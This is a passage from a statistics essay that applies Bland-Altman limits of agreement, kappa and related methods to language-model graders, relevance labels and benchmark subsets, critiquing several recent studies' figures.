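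This dependence on range is sometimes an advantage. Suppose a teacher's marks for a class average 70, with an SD of 2, and a useless grader gives every essay 70. The limits of agreement are about ±3.9, so the grader passes. Its concordance is zero, however, because its marks have no relation to the teacher's. Using it would do little harm in that class, but it would also give 70 to a terrible essay.

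Shuffling the pairs can catch this without a coefficient. If the limits remain acceptable when each candidate reading is paired with another item's reference reading, the items are too similar to test the method. Gerke tried this on 140 heart scans. The SD of the differences was 1.21 square centimetres for the real pairs and at least 7.12 in each of 1,000 shuffles, so the agreement was not due to a narrow range.

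A coefficient can also hide a mistake that would be obvious in the original units. Vallejos opens with a photograph in which random noise has replaced 1% of the pixels, and reports a correlation of 0.959 with the original but a concordance of −0.001. These can't both be right, because concordance is the correlation multiplied by C_b, which is always positive, so the two must have the same sign.

The intraclass correlation has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2012) repeats Bland and Altman's objection that it treats the two methods as a random sample from a population of methods, although the investigator wants to know about these two in particular. That objection doesn't apply when the graders are a sample, such as ten teachers from a large pool, and the question is how well any one of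 them separates good essays from bad.

### Tolerance intervals and tests

*To tolerate or to agree* is a tutorial on the tolerance interval, the closest alternative to the limits of agreement. A tolerance interval contains at least 95% of future differences with a stated level of confidence, so it combines the limits and their uncertainty in a single range. If the differences are normally distributed, the investigator replaces 1.96 in the formula for the limits with a larger number that depends on the sample size. At 95% confidence, that number is 2.75 for 20 pairs and 2.14 for 200. The essay grader's interval is therefore −5.0 to 6.0 with 20 essays, which fails, and −3.8 to 4.8 with 200, which passes.

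A tolerance interval is a better basis for a verdict than the plain limits because its range already includes the uncertainty, so nobody can quote the range and leave the uncertainty out. Its disadvantage is that a wide interval may mean either that the methods disagree or only that the study was small, whereas readers can tell which from limits with separate confidence intervals.

Silveira and colleagues object that judging agreement from the plot is subjective because the researcher picks the threshold. They instead use three significance tests, which check whether the two methods have equal averages, whether their random errors are equally large, and whether a regression line that allows for error in both methods matches the line of equality. If no test finds a significant difference, they conclude that the methods are equivalent.

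The tests can help find what is wrong with a method. Subtraction is enough to correct a bias, but reducing excess noise requires a better instrument or more readings. When used to decide whether two methods agree, though, the tests have the same fault as the t-test. Silveira and colleagues concede near the end of their paper that failing to reject the null hypothesis "is not enough" and that some of the classic data sets may be too small to establish equivalence. This undermines their description of the peak flow meters as strictly equivalent. The tests also still require judgment, because a 5% significance level is a choice too and has no connection with what happens to a patient.

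An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the methods differ by more than the acceptance limit. The methods pass only if the data reject that hypothesis, so noise and small samples make passing harder. Gerke lists several versions of the test. Requiring both outer confidence bounds to fall inside the acceptance limit has much the same effect.

The choice of statistic often changes the conclusion. Brousseau et al. found that 10 of their 29 publications reached different conclusions on the same data depending on the method. In nine of the ten, the limits of agreement indicated that the methods disagreed, while the alternative indicated that they agreed. The reviewers sometimes had to infer a conclusion that the original paper did not give, and three of those nine publications analysed the same 17 people with peak flow meters. Even so, the results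 suggest that researchers are more likely to report agreement if they use a statistic other than the limits of agreement.

### What researchers report in practice

Zaki and colleagues examined 210 comparisons of medical instruments published from 2007 to 2009. Of these, 178 (85%) used Bland and Altman's method, but 58 used a correlation coefficient and 38 compared averages, often alongside the limits. Twenty studies (10%) relied only on methods that Bland and Altman had shown to be unsuitable. One of these compared three ways of measuring how much fat people eat, found correlations between 0.18 and 0.58, and reported "good concordance". A poor analysis leaves an instrument's accuracy unknown, so some of the twenty may work well. Zaki and colleagues therefore go too far when they worry that one in ten validated instruments may be inaccurate.

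Later audits found that researchers had adopted the calculation but not the reasoning around it. In *Reporting of method comparison studies*, Abu-Arafeh, Jordan and Drummond (2016) scored 42 papers from five leading anaesthesia journals against a 13-item list. Nearly all the papers plotted the bias and reported the limits of agreement, but more than half had set no acceptance limit in advance, and few gave confidence intervals for the limits of agreement.

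Sample sizes are also often hard to justify. *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2022) found that only 27 of 82 medical agreement studies (33%) explained theirs. The 41 studies that used limits of agreement had a median of 65 subjects, enough to estimate each limit to within about 0.42 s. For the essay grader, that is 0.85 points either way, which is more than the gap between its upper limit and the acceptance limit.

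Gerke compared seven published checklists for reporting a Bland-Altman analysis and found broad support for fixing the acceptance limit before the study. He then applied the longest checklist to the heart scans from his own hospital. The limits of agreement were about ±2.4 square centimetres, for an average area of 24.1 square centimetres. Nobody had set an acceptance limit beforehand, so he had to judge whether these were narrow enough after the results were in.

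## Language-model graders compared with human graders

Four recent studies apply Bland-Altman analysis to language-model graders. Two compare the marks that models and teachers give to university exams, and two compare labels for how relevant a document is to a search query. None set an acceptance limit in advance, so readers have to judge whether the agreement is close enough for a particular use.

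### An exam with 20 marks

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to mark a handwritten computer graphics exam at a Saudi university. The answers mixed Arabic and English and included drawings. Claude Code read the marking scheme, divided 60 papers among ten copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and finished in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, had already marked 20 of these papers without seeing the model's marks.

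The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97. AlGhamdi subtracted Claude Code's total from the human total and found a bias of −0.68 marks, with limits of agreement of −2.01 and 0.66. Claude Code therefore marked 0.68 higher on average, and its total for one student might be up to 2.0 marks above the human total or 0.7 below it. In the discussion, AlGhamdi reverses the direction and writes that most of Claude Code's totals will fall between about two marks below the human's and just under one mark above. Bland and Altman's similar slip with the peak flow meters was harmless, but an instructor who relied on this one would look for students whom Claude Code had marked too harshly, when it is much more likely to have marked too generously.

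The limits of agreement span only 2.7 marks, or 13% of the scale, but the grade boundaries are at 10, 14 and 17, so a difference of two marks can easily change a grade. Claude Code had instructions to flag any total within two marks of a boundary for human review, just as the teacher re-marks a band of essays in the pass-mark example. This rule implies an acceptance limit of two marks, which is almost exactly where the lower limit of agreement falls.

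With only 20 papers, the limits are also uncertain. The standard error of each is 1.71 × 0.68/√20, or 0.26 marks, and multiplying by 2.09 gives a margin of 0.54. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −2.6 to −1.5 for the lower limit and 0.1 to 1.2 for the upper one. The exact formula puts the outer bounds at −2.7 and 1.4. (The published t-statistic of −4.18 implies an s of 0.73 instead of 0.68, which would move each limit out by another 0.1.)

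A bigger problem is that AlGhamdi revised 18 of the grades after comparing them. Wherever the two graders differed by at least half a mark on a question, AlGhamdi checked both grades against the marking scheme. Eight revisions raised a human grade to match Claude Code's, and seven corrected Claude Code's grade. Such corrections make sense when deciding students' final grades, but they remove some of the disagreement that the analysis is supposed to measure. If each of these 15 revisions closed a gap of half a mark, they reduced the bias by 15 × 0.5/20, or nearly 0.4 marks. The original bias would then have been a little over 1 mark.

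A separate sample of 15 papers, whose grades AlGhamdi did not change, supports the same conclusion. Claude Code marked these papers twice, a week apart, and its marks were on average 1.18 above the human's on the first run and 1.37 above on the second. AlGhamdi gives no limits of agreement for this sample, but s can't be smaller than the scatter of Claude Code's marks around the best-fitting straight line, which is their SD times √(1 − r²). This is 3.68 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 1.15, for the first run and about 1.4 for the second. The upper limit of agreement therefore puts Claude Code's total at least 3.4 marks above the human's on the first run and at least 4.1 above on the second.

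The differences between the two runs had an SD of about 1.03, so the noise in a single run has an SD of 1.03/√2, or 0.73. That noise alone would give an s of 0.73 even if the human grader were perfect, but the published s for the 20 papers is only 0.68. The gap could be due to chance in samples this small, but together with the revised grades it suggests that the published limits are too narrow.

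AlGhamdi concludes that Claude Code can help mark objective and short questions if a person checks every drawing and every paper near a grade boundary. This is sensible, but going by the unrevised grades, the person would have to check every paper within about four marks of a boundary, which is nearly the whole class. If the instructor subtracted the bias first, about three marks would be enough.

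### Small biases and large disagreements

In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 short answers from an operating systems exam in which students wrote Linux commands. Each question was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, and three instructors independently marked every answer. Four language models then marked the same answers, once with the instructors' rubric and once without it.

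The comparison of the instructors with one another gave a bias of −0.008 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.010 to −0.005. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues say that this is not significant and could be random variation. But the interval excludes zero, so by the usual rule the bias is significant. They could have said instead that it is too small to matter on a single answer. (The interval may be too narrow, because each student supplied up to 16 of the answers, but they don't make that argument.)

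The −0.008 is also a poor summary of how the instructors differ, because it apparently averages the biases of the three pairs. With instructors A, B and C, the differences A − B, A − C and B − C add up to 2(A − C), so B cancels out. If the second difference were written as C − A, the total would always be zero. Over the whole exam, marked out of 10, A's average was 5.33 and C's was 5.54. A bias that looks negligible on each answer can still affect who passes. B failed 44.8% of the students and C failed 39.1%.

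For the models, the table shows the bias (model minus the instructors' consensus) and the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign.

| Model | Bias, no rubric | Bias, rubric | Average size, no rubric | Average size, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.070 | −0.039 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | −0.057 | −0.014 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| GLM 5 | −0.093 | −0.051 | 0.170 | 0.126 |
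| GPT 5.2 | −0.070 | −0.016 | 0.184 | 0.132 |

Every model graded more harshly than the instructors, but Claude Code graded more generously than AlGhamdi, so models do not consistently err in one direction. The rubric cut GPT 5.2's bias by more than three quarters but cut the average size of its differences by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in both directions, which cancel out in the bias.

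This is why the limits of agreement matter, but Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues define them in their methods and then report the biases without them. We can still calculate their minimum width from the table. The mean squared difference is at least the square of the average absolute difference, so when Gemini uses the rubric, the standard deviation of its differences, s, is at least √(0.100² − 0.014²), or 0.099, and its limits are at least as wide as −0.21 to 0.18. A difference of 0.2 is most of the mark on a question worth 0.25 but much less serious on one worth 1.25. A single pair of limits for both would be misleading, since larger questions leave room for larger differences. Dividing each score by the question's maximum would make the questions more comparable.

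The instructors differed from each other by 0.028 points on average, compared with 0.100 for the best model. The true gap is wider, because the models were compared with an average of several human graders, which is less noisy than a single grader's scores. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this advantage on three software-engineering benchmarks and found that the best previously reported model graders fell short of a human grader overall.

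Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues' figures don't really support their claim that agreement "declined consistently" as questions became more complex, which is their reason for recommending that simple questions be left to a model and complex ones to people. With the rubric, Claude's intraclass correlation with the instructors was 0.894 on the simplest of four levels, fell to 0.836 on the second, and rose again to 0.865 on the most complex. GLM 5 followed the same pattern, and GPT 5.2 did best on the second level. Only Gemini's agreement declined almost steadily, and by just 0.011.

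### Labels from 0 to 3

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human assessors in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (June 2025). They used a public collection of search results with 82 queries and about 22,000 passages, labelled from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Researchers use such labels to test search engines, but producing them by hand is expensive.

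Rahmani and colleagues report a bias of about 0.28 and limits of about −2.1 and 1.62. These figures can't all be right, because the bias always lies midway between the limits, and the midpoint here is −0.24. They also say that GPT-4 gives higher labels than people, but then call the bias negative. Most likely they subtracted GPT-4's labels from the human ones, got −0.28, and left out the minus sign. The limits would then be −2.18 and 1.62, assuming −2.18 was truncated to −2.1. On this reading GPT-4's labels are higher on average, which fits the paper's other findings that GPT-4 gave fewer 0s and more 1s than the assessors did and that search systems scored higher on its labels.

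The width of the limits matters more than the sign of the bias. The limits imply an s of about 0.97 on a scale only three points long. The human labels themselves have an SD of about 0.96, and their average is 0.64 because 62% of them are 0. A program that labeled every passage 1 without reading it would have a bias of −0.36 and limits of −2.24 and 1.53, almost the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4 is surely a better judge of relevance than this program, but the bias and limits don't show that.

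### What a short scale does to the plot

On a scale from 0 to 3 there are only 16 possible pairs of labels, so 22,000 judgments land on at most 16 points in the plot. Points that share a human label Y lie on the line D = 2(M − Y), where D is the difference (model minus human) and M is the mean. Points that share a model label lie on lines sloping the other way. The plot shows which pairs occurred at least once, but not how often. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the wide spread of points may mean that GPT-4 behaves differently on different queries, but a handful of large disagreements among the 22,000 labels would produce the same spread.

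The largest possible difference also shrinks towards the ends of the scale. Two labels with a mean of M can't differ by more than 2M or 6 − 2M, whichever is smaller, so the possible points on the plot form a diamond. At a mean of 2.5, the labels must be 2 and 3, so the difference is 1 or −1, and the limits of about −2.2 and 1.6 are wider than any difference that can occur.

The normal formula can give limits beyond the largest possible difference. Suppose passages are labelled from 0 to 3, and a grader agrees with people on 70% of them but gives a 3 to the other 30%, all of which people labelled 0. The bias is 0.9 and the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 1.37, so the upper limit is 3.6, above the maximum possible difference of 3.

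The bias also tends to depend on the label because the scale has ends. A grader can only err upward on a passage that people label 0 and only downward on one they label 3. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), which describes how researchers produced the GPT-4 labels, reports that GPT-4 agreed with the assessors on only 28% of the passages they considered perfectly relevant. So GPT-4 rates irrelevant passages too high and the best ones too low. Its labels are too high on average largely because the collection has more than seven irrelevant passages for every perfectly relevant one.

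For scales this short, a table of disagreements is more useful than a plot. Here is an invented example with 200 passages.

| Human label | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 2 | Grader gives 3 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 25 | 5 | 0 | +0.29 |
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 8 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −0.90 |

The bias is 0.03 and the limits are −1.4 and 1.5, which suggest a noisy grader with no systematic error. The table shows that it missed 14 of the 20 best passages, which would worry anyone building a search engine. (As in any comparison against a noisy reference, noise in the human labels may account for part of the pattern.)

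If a single number is needed, weighted kappa is the usual choice for ordered labels. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would result from pairing the two graders' labels at random. With the common quadratic weights,

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference under random pairing).

In the example this is 1 − 0.535/1.760, or 0.70. The program that labels everything 1 gets a kappa of zero, because pairing its labels at random doesn't change the amount of disagreement. Kappa can therefore distinguish this program from GPT-4, unlike the limits of agreement.

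Quadratic weighted kappa is the same statistic as the concordance coefficient, so it rises and falls with how much the items vary. AlGhamdi reports it for each exam question. On each of two one-mark questions, Claude Code gave exactly the human mark on 60% of the papers, and the average differences were similar, at 0.20 and 0.25 marks, but weighted kappa was 0.71 for one question and 0.15 for the other. It is safest to compare kappas only when they come from the same items. The limits of agreement are still the better statistic for totals such as a mark out of 20, which have many possible values and seldom fall near either end of the scale.

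### Graders that answer yes or no

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, reduced the labels in two older search collections to relevant or not relevant. Two such labels can differ only by −1, 0 or 1, so they plotted agreement scores instead of label differences. For each query they calculated Gwet's AC1, which measures how often a model and the human assessors agree beyond chance. They did this separately for documents that a clustering program had put into dense groups of similar material and for those it had left ungrouped. For GPT-4o, the bias was larger and the limits of agreement were wider in the dense groups, and they concluded that models and people disagree mostly in those groups.

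This is a doubtful use of the method. The limits are in units of agreement, so they don't show how often a label is wrong. Mohtadi and Demartini say the plot compares model–human agreement with human–human agreement, but they describe only one set of human labels, so it is unclear where the human–human agreement comes from. AC1 also depends on how many documents are relevant. In one of their collections 85% are not, and a grader that always answered "not relevant" would have an AC1 of 0.83. Mohtadi and Demartini chose AC1 because ordinary kappa drops to zero when labels are so unbalanced, but zero is the right score for that grader. The lower agreement in the dense groups might only mean that those groups contain more relevant documents.

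For yes/no labels it is more useful to ask how far the grader's overall rate of yes answers will be from the true rate. That depends on two properties of the grader. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real yes cases that it labels yes, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of real no cases that it labels yes. If the true rate is p, then

reported rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

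Subtracting p gives the bias:

bias = FPR − p(1 − TPR + FPR).

Suppose a model checks whether answers are correct, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

| True rate | Reported rate | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| 90% | 81.5% | −8.5 |

When few answers are correct, the grader has many chances to accept a wrong answer and few to reject a right one, so it overestimates the share that are correct. It underestimates that share when most answers are correct. This is proportional bias, and it occurs even if the grader's error rates stay the same. A developer who tested the grader on a set with one third correct answers would find no bias, and could then underrate a strong system by 8.5 points.

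The reported rate is 0.05 + 0.85p, so the grader also shrinks every gap between systems by 15%. Systems at 10% and 90% would appear 68 points apart instead of 80. Their order would still be right, provided the TPR and FPR are the same for both.

### Bias that depends on which system wrote the answer

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) often differ between the systems it grades. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined this problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which looks at tests of whether AI systems comply with harmful requests. Testers often disguise the requests to get past a system's safeguards, and another model usually judges whether each attack worked. Researchers rank systems by safety using the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks judged successful.

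In one example, attacks succeed equally often against two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The TPR and FPR in the table follow from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

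System B looks much less safe than system A only because the judge wrongly flags more of its responses and misses fewer real successes. The judge's bias is −4 points for one system and +10 for the other, so someone who checked the judge on a mixture of responses from both would find an average bias of 3 points and might think it harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice. Two kinds of judge, one of them based on GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. Comparing attacks has the same problem as comparing systems. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may cause a system to produce rambling responses that judges wrongly count as successes.

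Rahmani and colleagues found a similar effect in search. They used regression to compare search systems' scores under human and GPT-4 labels, on two standard measures of how well a system ranks relevant documents near the top. On mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4's labels raised the scores of GPT-based systems by 0.032 more than those of traditional systems. They raised the scores of systems that combined GPT with the older model T5 by 0.027 less than those of traditional systems. Neither difference was significant on the other measure, so the evidence for favouritism is fairly weak. GPT-4's labels raised scores overall by much more than these differences, but an equal rise for every system would not change their ranking.

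Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. The same advice applies to a Bland-Altman analysis, where each system should have its own bias estimate, or at least its own colour on the plot. Separate estimates require many human labels. With 50 real successes from one system, a true positive rate near 0.9 still has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The labels can also help to correct the measured rates.

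### A regression with a term for each grader and system

A regression can estimate a grader's bias towards particular systems while it compares the systems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for doing both jobs at once, which the institute's researchers published in July 2025. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as the result of a hidden continuous quantity:

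position = overall level + grader effect + system effect + grader-by-system effect.

Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into the scores that graders can give. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, a position between the third and fourth cutpoints corresponds to a score of 4. The actual score can vary around that, so the model assigns a probability to each possible score. The model estimates the cutpoints from the data. It suits short scales because it never predicts an impossible score. The analysis is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values, called a credible interval.

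The grader effect is similar to the bias in a Bland-Altman analysis. The grader-by-system effect shows whether a grader treats one system differently from another. In one example, a fictional researcher named Florence compares two language models, A and B. She marks the answers herself and also uses two model graders, one from A's family and one from B's, to see whether the graders favour models from their own family.

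Suppose Florence gives system A an average score of 7.0 and system B an average of 6.0, while the grader related to A gives them 6.8 and 5.0. The grader scores A 0.2 points lower than Florence does and B 1.0 point lower, so its average bias is −0.6. Both prefer A, so the grader's preference alone is not evidence of favouritism. But the gap between the systems is 1.8 points in the grader's scores and 1.0 in Florence's, so the grader favours A by 0.8 points relative to her.

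Dubois and colleagues fit the full regression to simulated scores. In their results, System A does better, both model graders score more harshly than Florence, and the grader related to A appears to favour it. But the credible intervals for that grader's treatment of the two systems partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues say a firmer conclusion would need more data. Because the scores are simulated, the example shows how to look for self-preference but can't show how common it is.

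The framework assumes that all graders share the same cutpoints, so a grader effect pushes every score in the same direction. GPT-4's search labels don't fit this assumption, because GPT-4 raised many 0s to 1s but also withheld 3s. Modelling these labels properly would need separate cutpoints for each grader. Grader effects are also in units of the hidden scale, so Florence would have to simulate scores from the model to express them in points.

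Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader effect as negligible if its whole credible interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on the hidden scale. They derive this range from a convention about standardized effects, not from how Florence will use the scores, so an acceptance limit based on her decision would be better. A negligible grader effect is enough for choosing between two systems, but it does not show how far one score may be from the human's. A teacher who uses a model to mark one student's exam would still need the limits of agreement.

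## Benchmark subsets and fast approximations compared with full computation

Sometimes the reference is the full version of a calculation that the candidate method shortens. A developer can test a language model on 100 questions from a benchmark instead of all 10,000. Someone studying the inside of a neural network can approximate the effect of each part instead of measuring every effect separately. Both would use the full calculation if they had the resources, so for their purposes it has no error, unlike scores from human graders, which are noisy. It can therefore go on the horizontal axis of the plot.

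Six recent studies of benchmarks and fast approximations are relevant to such comparisons. None of them used Bland-Altman analysis, so every bias and pair of limits below comes from applying the method to their published figures or to invented examples.

### How far a random subset strays from the full benchmark

The spread of the differences between a random subset and the full benchmark follows from a formula. Give each question a score of 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. If the model is right on a share p of all N questions, these scores have a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A subset never includes the same question twice, which reduces the variance further, by a factor of about 1 − n/N. If D is the subset score minus the full score, then

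SD of D ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N).

The second factor is zero when the subset contains every question. The bias averages zero over all possible random subsets. The table gives 1.96 times the SD, in percentage points, for a benchmark of 10,000 questions.

| Accuracy on the full benchmark | Limits, 100 questions | Limits, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±2.9 |
| 70% | ±8.9 | ±2.7 |
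| 90% | ±5.9 | ±1.8 |
| 95% | ±4.3 | ±1.3 |

A single pair of limits for models between 50% and 95% accuracy would be too narrow for the weak models and too wide for the strong ones. Taking logarithms makes this worse, because the scatter shrinks rather than grows as accuracy rises above 50%. With 100 questions, the SD at 70% accuracy is 2.1 times the SD at 95%, and taking logarithms raises that ratio to 2.9. Using the logarithm of the error rate instead overcorrects, giving the 95% model 2.9 times the scatter of the 70% model, and it is undefined for a model with no errors.

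The arcsine of the square root of the accuracy has a nearly constant scatter, but limits in those units are hard to interpret. The formula is simpler because it gives the limits at each accuracy directly. It applies only to random subsets; for subsets chosen another way, the limits have to come from data. The normal approximation also fails near the ends of the scale. At 99% accuracy, a subset of 100 questions contains one error on average, and D can't be more than 1 point above zero.

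### A subset inside its own reference

The full score includes the subset's questions, so the two scores agree partly by construction. The full score is n/N times the subset score plus (1 − n/N) times the score on the remaining questions. Subtracting it from the subset score gives

subset − full = (1 − n/N) × (subset − remaining questions).

Suppose a subset contains 9,000 of 10,000 questions, and a model scores 10 points higher on it than on the other 1,000. The subset score is then only 1 point above the full score.

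A developer who wants the full-benchmark score can take this agreement at face value, because the subset's questions also count towards that score. The factor √(1 − n/N) in the formula for the SD accounts for this overlap. But if the developer treats the benchmark as a sample of some wider task, such as answering physics questions in general, the overlap makes the subset look better than it is, and it is fairer to compare the subset with the remaining questions.

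Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, compared a subset with the full set in this way. Their benchmark tests how well language models review machine-learning papers. Another model scores the reviews from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correctness and verifiability (whether a reader could check the reviewer's claims). The full set has 3,900 papers, but most experiments used a subset of 1,300, with 100 from each of 13 conference years. Sampling evenly by year should make the subset slightly more precise than a simple random sample if scores differ from year to year.

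To check the subset, Deng and colleagues scored four models on all 3,900 papers. These scores differed from the subset scores by an average of 0.026 points in absolute value, and the models' overall scores stayed in the same order. The subset's 1,300 papers are a third of the full set, so if each score is a plain average over papers, each difference is two thirds of the difference between the subset and the other 2,600 papers. The average absolute difference between the subset and those other papers is therefore about 0.039 points, which is still small on a scale from 1 to 5.

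However, using the subset instead of the full set changes one comparison with human reviewers. On the subset, the humans scored 3.55 for correctness and the model QwQ-32B 3.54. On the full set, the humans scored 3.50 and QwQ-32B 3.55. Both gaps are small, but whether the model appears to have caught up with the humans depends on which set is used.

### Models that share the same questions

For verifiability, the subset scores were higher than the full scores for all four models and for the human reviewers, by 0.01 to 0.08 points. The bias is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.09 if the five differences are treated as independent. They are not independent, because all five subset scores come from the same 1,300 papers, which may have been slightly easier in this respect. Another sample could just as well have lowered all five scores, so this result is not good evidence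 that testing on fewer papers inflates verifiability scores.

The size of this effect depends on how similar the models are. Suppose 50 models each score 70% on a full benchmark of 10,000 questions, and a developer tests them all on the same 100 of those questions. The SD of D is 4.6 points for each model. If the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers is 0.5, the correlation between their differences is also 0.5. Half of the variance in D is then luck shared by all the models, and the rest is specific to each model.

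In a Bland-Altman analysis of these 50 models, the error they share from the choice of questions goes into the bias, and only the remaining error goes into s, which is about 3.2 points. The usual standard error of the bias is 3.2/√50, or 0.46. But across different sets of 100 questions, the bias would vary with an SD of about 3.3 points, seven times as much. Adding more models hardly reduces this variation, because they are all scored on the same questions.

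The limits therefore depend on how the developer will use the subset. If they always use these 100 questions, they can estimate the bias from the 50 models and subtract it, and the limits for a similar new model are about ±6.3 points. If they draw new questions each time, they can't know the bias in advance, and the limits are ±8.9 points. To check a sampling procedure rather than one sample, they need to repeat the comparison on many subsets.

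### Getting the order right without getting the scores right

Shared errors matter less when the only question is which of two models is better. If D_A and D_B are the differences for models A and B, the error in the estimated gap between them is D_A − D_B, so a constant bias cancels. If the remaining errors are independent, the SD of this error is √2 × s. For the 50 models this SD is 4.6 points, so the estimated gap between two of them will usually be within 8.9 points of the true gap. Testing each model on its own random questions would raise the 8.9 points to 12.6, because the models would no longer share the error that comes from the choice of questions.

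The same reasoning applies when the candidate and the reference are two graders. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models plan military operations. Each model read ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis and wrote a brief for the planning staff. GPT-5.6 checked the brief against a list of requirements written by experts. A brief that met every requirement and made none of the listed mistakes would score 1.

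Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 also graded the same briefs from ten of the models. The results below are their average scores for each model minus GPT-5.6's.

| Grader | Bias | s | Limits of agreement | Rank correlation with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.039 | 0.021 | −0.003 to 0.081 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.093 | 0.019 | 0.055 to 0.131 | 0.94 |

Claude's bias is more than twice Gemini's, but Claude preserves the order of the models at least as well because its s is no larger. GPT-5.6 and Claude give quite different estimates of how much of the task a model can do. GPT-5.6's estimates are probably the best of the three, since it agreed most closely with four trained planners on a sample of verdicts. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to show what a good score would be.

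They describe the other graders as more lenient by a "roughly constant offset", which slightly overstates how constant it is. Gemini, which also graded all twenty models in the main experiment, scored them 0.033 higher than GPT-5.6 on average, but the individual differences ranged from −0.020 to 0.083. With an s of 0.023, the gap between two models can change by about 0.06 in either direction when the grader changes. Neighbouring models in the ranking are only 0.014 apart on average, so some are bound to change places. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, ranked twelfth with GPT-5.6 as the grader and eighth with Gemini.

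### From rank correlations to detectable gaps

Researchers have usually validated a shortened or new benchmark by correlating its scores or rankings with those of an established one. A popular choice is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.74 means that they put 13% of the pairs in opposite orders.

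*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of correlation to judge whether benchmarks agree, using more than 40 benchmarks. The result depended heavily on which models were included. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. It was generally lower for models with neighbouring ranks than for a random selection, just as the correlation between two graders falls when the answers are similar in quality. Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a high correlation. One group required 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, although Kendall's tau tends to be about 0.2 lower than the ordinary correlation on the same data.

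Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, combining several established benchmarks into one reference, and reporting results for close competitors separately. Together, these steps cut the SD of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. They also suggest accepting a benchmark if its correlation with the reference is no more than one SD below the average for other benchmarks. This is a weaker idea, because a benchmark that agrees poorly with the reference could pass if the others do too. An acceptance limit derived from the data under test has the same flaw.

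Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be before a small subset reliably puts them in the right order. They sorted pairs of models by the gap between their full benchmark scores and counted how often the subset ranked each pair the same way as the full benchmark. The *minimum detectable ability difference* is the smallest gap at which the rankings matched at least 80% of the time. If it is 5 points, the subset will usually put two models that score 60% and 65% on the full benchmark in the right order.

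Yauney and colleagues used published answers from hundreds of models on four benchmarks to compare random sampling with several more sophisticated ways of choosing questions. One of these, Anchor Points, groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together and picks one from each group. In each of 50 trials, they generally used 300 models to choose the questions and 50 others to test the choice.

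With only ten questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions from many academic subjects. Anchor Points did best at this size. On MMLU, an older and easier benchmark, random sampling could reliably order models only if they were at least 20 points apart. With about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could detect gaps of 2 points or less.

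The results for random sampling fit the formula for subset error. If exactly one of two models is right on a share d of the questions, a subset of n of the benchmark's N questions measures the gap between their scores with an error whose SD is about √(d/n) × √(1 − n/N). The subset ranks the models correctly 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 times this SD. Counting ties as failures raises the required gap by about half a point with 100 questions and one point with 50. If d is 22%, the detectable gap is 4.4 points with 100 questions and 6.6 with 50, exactly the values Yauney and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro. The 22% is a guess that fits the first value, so only the second tests the formula.

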